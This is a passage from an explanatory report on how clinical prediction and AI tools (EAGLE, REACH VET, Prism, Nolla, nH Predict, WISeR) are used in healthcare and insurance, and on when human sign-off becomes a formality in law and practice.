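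Later trials also found more diagnoses with the software. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined EAGLE with trials in Taiwan and Nigeria and found a 36 percent increase. They also give 19.5 percent as EAGLE's positive predictive value among patients who had a scan, but that figure is the share of all flagged patients who got a diagnosis, including the half who had no scan. Among flagged patients who had a scan, the flag was right about twice as often as Ahmed and colleagues suggest, though still wrong in about six cases out of ten.

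Clinicians also found disease that the software had missed. Among patients whose clinicians saw the software's results, scans showed an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less, the more serious range, in 102. The software had flagged 78 of them, and clinicians found the other 24 by scanning patients without a flag, according to figures in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). More than 80 percent of the unflagged patients never had a scan, so nobody knows how many other cases the software missed.

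EAGLE measured diagnoses. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor a similar trial with hospital inpatients was designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of the hospital. Thao and colleagues used a simulation to estimate an average gain of about five healthy days for each person screened, at a cost of $27,858 per extra year of healthy life, which is low by American standards. They assumed that everyone diagnosed would get treatment and benefit as much as patients in earlier drug trials did. That is optimistic, although 95 percent of the diagnosed patients did get at least one relevant prescription.

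### Why half the flagged patients had no scan

Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 clinicians from the EAGLE teams that had followed the flags most and least often. Some had declined a scan for good medical reasons, such as when the patient had known heart disease, end-stage liver failure or cancer, and another heart test would not have helped. One clinician who kept getting flags for people with known heart disease recalled, "I started almost disregarding."

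Other reasons had little to do with the patient. The emails arrived outside visits, so following up could mean an extra half-hour phone call. They went to the primary care clinician even when an emergency room clinician had ordered the ECG, and some recipients weren't sure whether the result was their responsibility. Several disliked the idea of calling a patient unexpectedly to say that a computer had flagged possible heart failure. Others worried that a patient could be billed several thousand dollars for a scan that turned out to be normal.

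The 349 flagged patients without a scan therefore include some whose clinicians made a sound decision not to order one and some whose email alerts were overlooked, and the published counts don't separate the two groups. A hospital that wanted to improve on EAGLE would need to know which group was larger, because a firmer instruction would help where the email was overlooked but would do harm where the clinician was right.

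### An assessment: the veterans' suicide-risk program

REACH VET, a Veterans Health Administration (VHA) program, uses software to prompt a conversation. Each month a model estimates every VHA patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and the program flags the 0.1 percent with the highest estimates. In 2021 it flagged about 6,800 people a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

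A coordinator at each facility receives the list. According to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, a clinician then contacts every veteran on the list, checks that they are getting the care they need, and reviews their treatment plan, while VHA tracks progress monthly. Clinicians are expected to make contact and review the plan in every case, but they decide whether the plan should change.

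The flag is an extremely weak predictor of death. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* reports a positive predictive value for suicide of 0.05 percent, or one flagged veteran in 2,000. The model flagged 0.1 percent of patients, who accounted for 1.9 percent of the suicides, and missed the other 98.1 percent. That is about 19 times as many suicides as random selection would be expected to capture, but well below the 30 to 60 times that early validation studies reported.

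The program nonetheless appears to do some good. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 veterans from before and after the program began. They found the program was associated with more outpatient visits, more written safety plans (a patient's own list of warning signs and people to contact), and fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. It was also associated with fewer nonfatal suicide attempts, but not with fewer suicide deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, point out that this analysis of deaths covered only six months. Suicide deaths are so rare that a study of that length could easily miss a real effect.

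Since VHA did not assign veterans to the program at random, something else may explain part of the improvement. But the result is plausible even with such a weak flag, because many of the 1,999 people who were not going to die that month have problems that a clinician can help with, and a call and a review of the treatment plan do them little harm. The same flag could not justify admitting a veteran to psychiatric care against their will.

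The model's accuracy limits how much the program can achieve. Even if outreach prevented every suicide among flagged veterans during the month ahead, the total would fall by only about 2 percent. The model did better for veterans involved with the criminal legal system, whose suicide rate is almost four times that of other VHA patients. It flagged about 18 percent of those who died by suicide, largely because it flagged far more veterans in this group. A flag in this group was only twice as likely to be right, at 0.10 percent. Researchers have since worked on retraining the model for these veterans.

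### A pop-up or a note in the chart

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed another suicide-risk model, VSAIL, which scores patients at the start of routine visits. It uses diagnosis codes, prescriptions, past visits, age, sex, race and a measure of neighborhood poverty, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*. For years the software calculated these scores without showing them to anyone.

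*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, published in 2025, reports a randomized trial of two ways to alert neurologists when VSAIL placed a patient at high risk. One was a pop-up that the neurologist had to deal with before continuing. The other put the same information in the patient's chart without interrupting. The trial covered 596 visits by 561 patients. Neurologists decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in person at 42 percent of visits with the pop-up, compared with 4 percent of visits without it.

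The model and the suggested step were the same in both groups, so the tenfold difference came from how the information appeared. A health system that put the bus driver's score in a side panel of the chart might find that almost nobody acted on it, however accurate it was.

The pop-up was also better timed than EAGLE's emails because it appeared while the patient was in the room. Neurologists still did not proceed to an assessment at more than half of the visits with a pop-up, so they evidently felt free to decline.

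The trial was far too small to show whether the extra assessments prevented any suicide attempts, and the researchers call for larger trials that also account for the burden of alerts. One pop-up for a small number of patients may work well because it is unusual. If the hospital added similar pop-ups for heart failure, falls and kidney disease, clinicians might start clicking through all of them.

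### Extra support: the PRISMATIC trial

The trial most relevant to the heart-failure score took place in Wales, and it went badly. It tested Prism, software commissioned by the Welsh government that estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Prism uses 37 items from general practice records, hospital records and local deprivation data, and sorts a practice's patients into four levels of risk. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, sets out a different kind of help for each level: individual case management for patients at the highest, chronic disease management for the next, support in looking after themselves for the third, and prevention for the lowest.

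All 32 general practices in the trial began without Prism. Each month for a year, two or three more practices got the software, with training and support from two local doctors who championed it. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare practices that have the software with those still waiting for it, and every practice eventually gets it.

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports that emergency admissions, which the researchers had hoped would fall, rose by about 1 percent among the 230,099 patients. Emergency department visits rose by 3 percent, outpatient visits by 5 percent and time in the hospital by 3 percent. National Health Service costs rose by £76 per patient, and the researchers found no evidence of benefit to patients that would justify the expense.

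These changes are small, and extra care is not always bad. Doctors who review a list of high-risk patients may find untreated problems and refer people for help they should have had earlier, which would fit with outpatient visits rising the most. Alternatively, doctors may be quicker to send a patient to the hospital just after seeing that patient described as likely to need an emergency admission. The overall figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

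A payment scheme makes the results harder to interpret. During the trial, the Welsh government began paying practices to list the 5 percent of their patients at highest risk, review a tenth of those listed, write a plan for each person reviewed, and hold at least four meetings a year about them. The local health board encouraged practices to use Prism for this, as *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* explains. A practice with 8,000 patients would list 400 and review 40. The scheme didn't require individual reviews for the other 360, so what happened to them depended on whether a doctor noticed the score and how the doctor interpreted it.

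The heart-failure score also predicts unplanned admissions over 12 months, and the health system would be unwise to assume that giving clinics the list will reduce them. It could copy the Welsh design by giving the list to a few clinics at a time, in random order, and comparing admissions, emergency visits and costs during the rollout. This would take little extra effort if the rollout had to be gradual anyway.

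### When a required step becomes a treatment decision

If a flag comes with no definite next step, staff may ignore it, as the neurologists mostly did with the passive version, or respond in ways that increase service use without clear benefit, as may have happened in Wales. Staff are more likely to act when the health system specifies the step, but the more firmly it does so, the more the flag works as an instruction.

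Medicine already has required steps. Under a standing order, a nurse can give a flu vaccine to anyone who meets criteria that a physician signed in advance, so the physician makes one decision for everyone who meets them. Similarly, if the heart-failure committee ruled that every flagged patient must have an echocardiogram, it would be ordering 2,000 scans for people it had never met. At the $1,801 per scan that Thao and colleagues assume, the scans would cost about $3.6 million, and 1,700 of them would be for people who would not be admitted for heart failure that year.

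Requiring a nurse to phone all 2,000 people is mainly a decision about the nurse's time. Requiring a scan goes further, because it may bring the patient a bill, a day off work and an unexpected finding that leads to more tests. A rule that started every flagged patient on a heart drug would be a treatment decision, whatever the vendor called the software.

For the cases in between, a practical test is whether anything a clinician learns about the individual patient after the flag can still change what happens. In EAGLE, a clinician who knew that a patient was dying of liver failure could decline the scan and give that as the reason. In REACH VET, the clinician had to make contact but could leave the treatment plan as it was. If a rule gives staff no way to decline, the flag in effect determines what happens to the patient.

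Some rules allow clinicians to refuse a suggestion in theory but make it hard in practice. One EAGLE clinician liked the idea of software preparing an order so that the clinician only had to approve it. This would save time, but if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, tired staff will approve orders they would never have written themselves. A health system can check for this by counting refusals. Clinicians in EAGLE left about half of the flagged patients unscanned. Only 15 percent of the patients flagged by the heart-failure list were heading for an admission, so if the nurses and physicians using it accepted 99 percent of its suggestions, they would probably have stopped making the decision themselves.

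The most promising compromise is to require staff either to take the suggested step or to record briefly why they didn't. EAGLE worked roughly this way, and more patients got a diagnosis. But no group in the trial got the flag without the reminders, so it is unclear how much the reminders helped. Clinicians also found them irritating. Recording a reason adds work, and staff may come to pick whichever reason is quickest.

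### Utah lets software prescribe

Utah has allowed software to go beyond decision support for one minor condition. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles, and get a treatment plan within about 15 minutes.

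The table lists the stages from the company's blog post, as quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
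| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The legal basis is an exception to Utah's rule that practicing medicine requires a state license. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can jointly relax a rule for one company for a limited time, which Utah calls "regulatory mitigation". The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla and the licensing division covers only the services in the company's proposal and states that it is not an endorsement. The agreement cannot waive federal law, so FDA keeps whatever authority it has over the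 software.

The safeguards are much stricter than those that usually apply to a risk flag. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. After a serious adverse event, the AI's independent prescribing is paused and physicians again review every case. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or self-insure, paying any claims itself. It may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

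Every prescription also goes out under a supervising physician's license. From the second stage, however, that physician may first review a case several days after the patient has started using the cream. A named person is still accountable, but the patient loses the protection of a check beforehand.

The test for leaving the first stage is also less demanding than it sounds. Even if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Acne creams rarely cause serious harm anyway, so the absence of such harm is weak evidence that the AI makes good decisions. Agreement with physicians' prescribing is more informative, but it doesn't measure whether patients' skin improves.

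### From refills to new prescriptions

Critics of Utah's program had worried about this kind of gradual expansion. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions but not start new ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians initially agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases.

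In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended that the state suspend the refill pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after a health system has accepted it, without the scrutiny the tool first received.

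Less than a year after the refill pilot began, the same state office allowed another company's AI, Nolla, to issue new prescriptions. This differs somewhat from what Mello described because Nolla is a different product and had its own review. The state's AI policy director also told KSL that members of the licensing board were involved this time, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. But Nolla's chief medical advisor already hopes to include patients from age 13, and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza.

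### What the pilot implies for risk flags

Nolla needed the state's permission because of what its software does, not because the software is inaccurate. A Utah hospital can show a nurse the bus driver's score without such an agreement, but it would probably need one before its software could prescribe the driver a heart drug on its own, even if the score were far more accurate than Nolla's face scans.

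Nolla's patients also differ from people on a risk list. They sought treatment, agreed to let an AI provide it, and supplied current photographs of the problem, while the driver did none of these things. The heart-failure software uses only old records, and a wrong heart drug can do far more damage than a wrong acne cream. Success in Utah would therefore be a poor argument for letting population flags trigger treatment.

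Most of Utah's conditions don't apply to risk flags because a clinician is supposed to make the decision. If clinicians approve whatever a flag suggests, their patients are in much the same position as Nolla's patients in the second stage of the pilot, but without the narrow list of drugs, the automatic exclusions or the weekly review. A health system that wants a flag to trigger a firmer step, such as automatically booking a scan, could copy the pilot's first stage by having two clinicians independently review the first 100 flagged patients. Automatic bookings would begin only if the clinicians agreed that nearly all of those patients needed a scan, which they almost certainly wouldn't for patients flagged by the heart-failure score.

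## When a prediction becomes a coverage decision

The purpose statement for the heart-failure score bars staff from using the score to approve or refuse coverage. Insurers hold many of the same records as health systems and can run similar software on them. An insurer that pays for care by the day has an obvious use for a prediction of how many days a patient will need.

### Predicted use and what a patient is owed

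Suppose the retired bus driver does go into the hospital with heart failure, and then moves to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physical therapy to people who aren't ready to go home. The insurer's software compares the driver's records with those of past patients and predicts a stay of 17 days. This is an estimate of the median stay for patients with similar records, so about half of them stayed longer.

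The plan's terms determine what the insurer owes the driver. Medicare covers up to 100 days in such a facility for a patient who needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and meets some other conditions. The predicted 17 days are not one of those conditions, so on day 17 somebody has to check whether the driver still needs that care, for example by finding out whether the driver can get out of bed safely and whether the nurses are still adjusting the drugs.

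An insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut off about half of these patients before similar patients went home, even if the prediction were perfectly accurate. Better software therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

Past stays are also a poor measure of need, because some patients leave when insurers stop paying. A model trained on stays that insurers cut short will predict short stays, much as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gave low scores to patients who had received less care. Once staff start ending stays on the predicted day, the next year's data will match the predictions almost exactly. The vendor could then report high accuracy even though it had mostly measured how closely staff followed the software.

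Insurers can still use such a prediction to budget, and a facility can use it to order a hospital bed for the driver's home in the second week instead of on the last afternoon. A reviewer could also schedule a new assessment for day 14. The prediction would then affect when someone examines the driver, and the examination would determine what the driver gets.

### A reviewer who never disagrees

Insurers usually put a person's name on a refusal, but it is harder to tell whether that person made the decision. For example, a physician might review 1,000 nursing-facility stays a year for an insurer, using software that proposes a last day of coverage for each patient. Company policy lets the physician choose a different day, but the physician's manager tracks how often the physician's date matches the software's and uses the figure in the annual evaluation. At the end of the year, the two dates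 match for all 1,000 stays.

If the insurer says that its physician considered 1,000 cases and agreed each time, the plausibility of that claim depends on how often a careful person would disagree on the merits. A clerk who checks whether applicants are over 65 should match a computer every time. But if a careful physician would disagree in only 1 percent of cases, the chance of 1,000 agreements in a row would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Half of similar patients stay longer than the median, so a careful physician should disagree with predicted stays far more often than that. A physician who agreed all 1,000 times has almost certainly stopped making the decisions.

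For flags in patient care, a practical test was whether anything a clinician learns about the patient can still change what happens. The imaginary physician passes this test on paper because the policy allows a different date. To check whether the physician passes in practice, an auditor could add 20 test files in which the chart plainly contradicts the prediction, such as a patient who broke a hip the day before the proposed last day of coverage. If the physician ends coverage on schedule in all 20, the software's predictions are determining coverage and the signature is a formality. If the physician catches most of them, the year of agreement looks much less suspicious. The auditor should also ask whether the physician can see the full chart, how many minutes each case gets, and whether disagreeing often affects the physician's pay.

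Insurers have a good reason to measure agreement, since reviewers vary and two patients in the same condition shouldn't get different coverage because their files went to different doctors. An insurer can measure that variation by giving the same file to two physicians and hiding the prediction from both. A target for agreement with the software, however, rewards physicians for matching the prediction even when it is wrong.

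Doctors can sign off on coverage denials without reviewing the patient's records, even when no AI is involved. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's chart. The software behind those refusals matched diagnosis codes against lists of approved tests and made no predictions. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine care that patients had already received.

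### nH Predict and the case against UnitedHealth

The best-known dispute of this kind is about nH Predict, a tool that closely resembles the imaginary insurer's software. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, developed the tool for post-acute care, the care patients receive after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's insurance arm has used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. According to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, nH Predict compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with a database of about six million past patients. It then estimates the patient's care needs, length of stay and discharge date.

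The families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override treating physicians and deny care that patients still needed. A company spokesperson told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is "used as a guide" to tell providers and families what help a patient may need. The spokesperson said the company decides coverage by applying Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

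News reports and social media posts often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90 percent. Zachary (2026) explains in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* that the figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and at least 18 of those were reversed, which leaves about 9,980 that nobody checked. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be far below 90 percent. It could still be high, and patients who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal either paid for the care themselves or went without it.

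The allegation closest to the thought experiment is that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes STAT's report of this, which relied on internal company documents, and no court has made a finding on it. On a 17-day stay, 1 percent is about four hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one stay run long only by ending others early.

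### What Senate staff found

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report based largely on documents from the three biggest Medicare Advantage insurers. The staff found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. According to the research institute CEPR, the staff also found disproportionate refusals of post-acute care at Humana and CVS, and CVS began an AI program in 2021 to cover less of this care.

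These figures are findings, and stronger evidence than the plaintiffs' allegations, but they don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. Many insurers relaxed prior authorization in 2020 because of the pandemic, so refusals would probably have risen afterwards anyway. The figures also count refused requests for approval, while much of the dispute over nH Predict concerns patients whose coverage ended after they had entered a facility.

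### Where the lawsuit stands

The court rulings so far are mostly procedural. In February 2025, Judge John R. Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and Tunheim framed the question as whether the company had kept to that statement when it allegedly used AI. The company may therefore have to defend its practice against what its documents said. Any organization that writes "a clinician makes the final decision" without checking that it's true takes the same risk.

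UnitedHealth then asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to begin with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients. The court refused. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to gain, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of pay, evaluation and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. It doesn't have to reveal the source code or the underlying data.

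The company objected that part of the request rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that question for later in the case. Records about staff incentives may help more to settle it than the source code would, because different offices could use the same code as a guide or as a quota.

The judge extended UnitedHealth's deadline to produce the documents to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to file expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, based on the rule that courts shouldn't second-guess prices filed with regulators (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to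 Amend*, 2026). The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) had allowed trial expert work until April 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

### The Medicare Advantage rule

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.101, requires a Medicare Advantage plan to apply Medicare's coverage criteria when it decides whether care is medically necessary, and to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's aren't fully established, and it must publish any it writes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, revised the regulation in 2023, and the changes have applied since January 2024. Under a related rule, a physician or another suitable health professional must review a denial before the plan issues it.

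In February 2024, CMS sent plans written answers about algorithms, saying that plans may use software to assist with coverage decisions but remain responsible for following the rules. Its main example describes software like nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will stay in post-acute care. A plan may use such a prediction, but it can't end coverage because of the prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer qualifies for that level of care. A plan also can't refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm's output alone. CMS also warned that software must not gradually change the published criteria, which could otherwise happen whenever a vendor retrained a model.

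The requirement to reassess the patient is the strongest part of the answers because someone has to establish the driver's condition on the day coverage ends, and records from day 1 can't show how well the driver walks on day 17. Without that requirement, a vendor could argue that its software already considers individual circumstances because it uses the driver's own age, diagnoses and test results.

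CMS did not address how much weight a reviewer may give the prediction after the reassessment, and it did not forbid plans from measuring how often reviewers agree with it. The physician in the thought experiment could open each chart, read a therapist's note, choose the software's date and appear to comply. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the government proposed rules in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI but never finalized them. The revised regulation may also have little bearing on the two members named in the UnitedHealth case, because their families sued before it applied.

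### SB 1120 and other state laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool must not "supplant" a provider's decision-making or base its output solely on a group dataset. State regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must review its performance periodically.

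SB 1120's ban on relying solely on group data comes close to separating a prediction from an entitlement, but it's hard to apply. Every length-of-stay model learns from a group and then uses facts about one patient, so an insurer could argue that the result doesn't rest solely on group data. The patient's lawyer could reply that the 17-day prediction came entirely from other people's stays. SB 1120 also doesn't limit how often or how quickly a physician may agree with the tool.

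A growing number of other states have changed their insurance laws in similar ways. The table lists one notable requirement from each of seven states and a gap that requirement leaves. Most of these laws have other provisions too.

| State | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an automated process can't be the sole basis | How far the peer may rely on the software |
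| Texas | Software may not make a refusal "wholly or partly", and the state may inspect it at any time | Whether software that selects and summarizes the file has partly made the refusal |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each medical-necessity refusal and use independent judgment | How anyone would prove independence |
| Alabama | Insurers using AI for prior authorization must base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances | Whether feeding the history into a model is enough |
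| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to patients, providers, the regulator and the public | How much weight the AI's output carries |
| Washington | AI must be applied fairly and must not discriminate, even indirectly | Refusals that are wrong but equally common in every group |
| Maryland | Reviewers may not use patient data beyond its intended purpose | Whether a prediction from properly used data may decide the case |

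Arizona's wording, which took effect in July 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem in the thought experiment because it bars the medical director from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. But a director who spends a minute on the chart and then accepts the software's date could still claim to have relied on both.

These laws mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, so many of them don't apply when an insurer's software rejects a claim because the plan excludes the service. They also don't cover a large share of patients. KFF points out that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself, and that federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules. Federal law entitles those workers to a "full and fair" review of a claim, but the government hasn't explained what that means when software is involved.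 The Labor Department sued one large claims administrator for allegedly refusing claims automatically and in bulk, without considering each patient. The parties settled, and the settlement included a fund for people whose claims had been wrongly refused.

Congress may also override some of the state laws. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed national AI standards that would displace "cumbersome" state rules while leaving general consumer protection alone. It is unclear whether a law like SB 1120 would be displaced.

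### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The government has been testing AI in its own coverage decisions since January 1, 2026. Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, had required advance approval for very few services. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must now either get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators, or face a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies carry out the reviews. WISeR differs from a population flag because a doctor has already requested a procedure for a particular patient, but its records offer an unusual chance to see who makes the decisions.

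Medicare's regional contractors still formally pay or refuse each claim, but if the technology company doesn't approve a request, the contractor has to refuse the later claim. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this arrangement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It concluded that the contractors "are bound by the determinations" of the companies, and that the model "effectively transfers decision-making authority". The contractor's refusal is a nominal decision because the contractor isn't free to decide otherwise, even on paper.

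The decision made inside the company is therefore the one that needs checking. CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal, but software can approve a request without that review. This difference is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain. The head of Humata, the company that handles Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of the cases in which the clinical data support approval (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

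However, the companies have a financial incentive to refuse coverage because they earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas Medicare's regional contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews. A company gets nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and CMS can withhold payment or end the contract for poor performance. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records, found that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. The clinicians who sign refusals work for organizations that earn this money, though they may never receive any of it themselves.

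It is unclear whether the companies make the final decisions. An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claimed that CMS employees make them and that the technology plays little part, which conflicts with GAO's reading of the official notice. The two accounts could both be accurate, because GAO was describing how CMS designed the program and the engineer was describing how it runs. A patient could reasonably get three different answers about who refused an injection.

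### What the WISeR records contain

EFF released about 1,000 pages of documents in September 2026. In the first three months after the launch, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, warned that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request until the software was.

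*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on October 27. They include letters, described in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS questioned Virtix about "denial patterns" and about blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

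The blank letters are more serious than they may sound, because a patient can't tell from one whether anybody considered the case individually, and a doctor can't tell what to send with the next request. But Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. On a feedback form that probably attracted people with complaints, doctors in Ohio did report patients crying in pain while they waited. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

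None of these records show how often clinicians overrule the software, which would be the most useful figure. The closest available data is Cohere Health's own, from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the company approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review. If those figures are accurate, 22 of every 38 requests that weren't approved at first were approved later, so the physicians weren't simply confirming the initial results. However, some of those requests may have been approved only because the doctor's office sent a missing document, and the figures don't show whether the remaining refusals were right.

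WISeR seems to reduce the use of the procedures it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services outside the program didn't change significantly. CMS chose these procedures because it considers them prone to waste, so some of the drop is probably beneficial. But long delays and wrongful refusals would also reduce use, and a count of procedures can't distinguish their effects from avoided waste.

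The pilot's future depends partly on Congress. GAO found that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate declined, by a vote of 46 to 50, to take up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the program, but Congress instead passed a stopgap law, which expires on December 11, that left it running. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists services that could be added in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances. Delaying either by even a few days could do far more damage than delaying a steroid injection.

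### The SCHUFA ruling

A European court has dealt with a credit case in which one organization produced a score and another issued the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, produces scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

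Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the organization that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would owe the loan applicant no explanation of an automated decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

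Under this reasoning, the software's proposed date in the thought experiment would count as the decision, because the physician follows it every time. GAO reached a similar conclusion about WISeR under an unrelated American law. Both conclusions depend on what the second party does with the result, with little weight given to whose name is on the letter.

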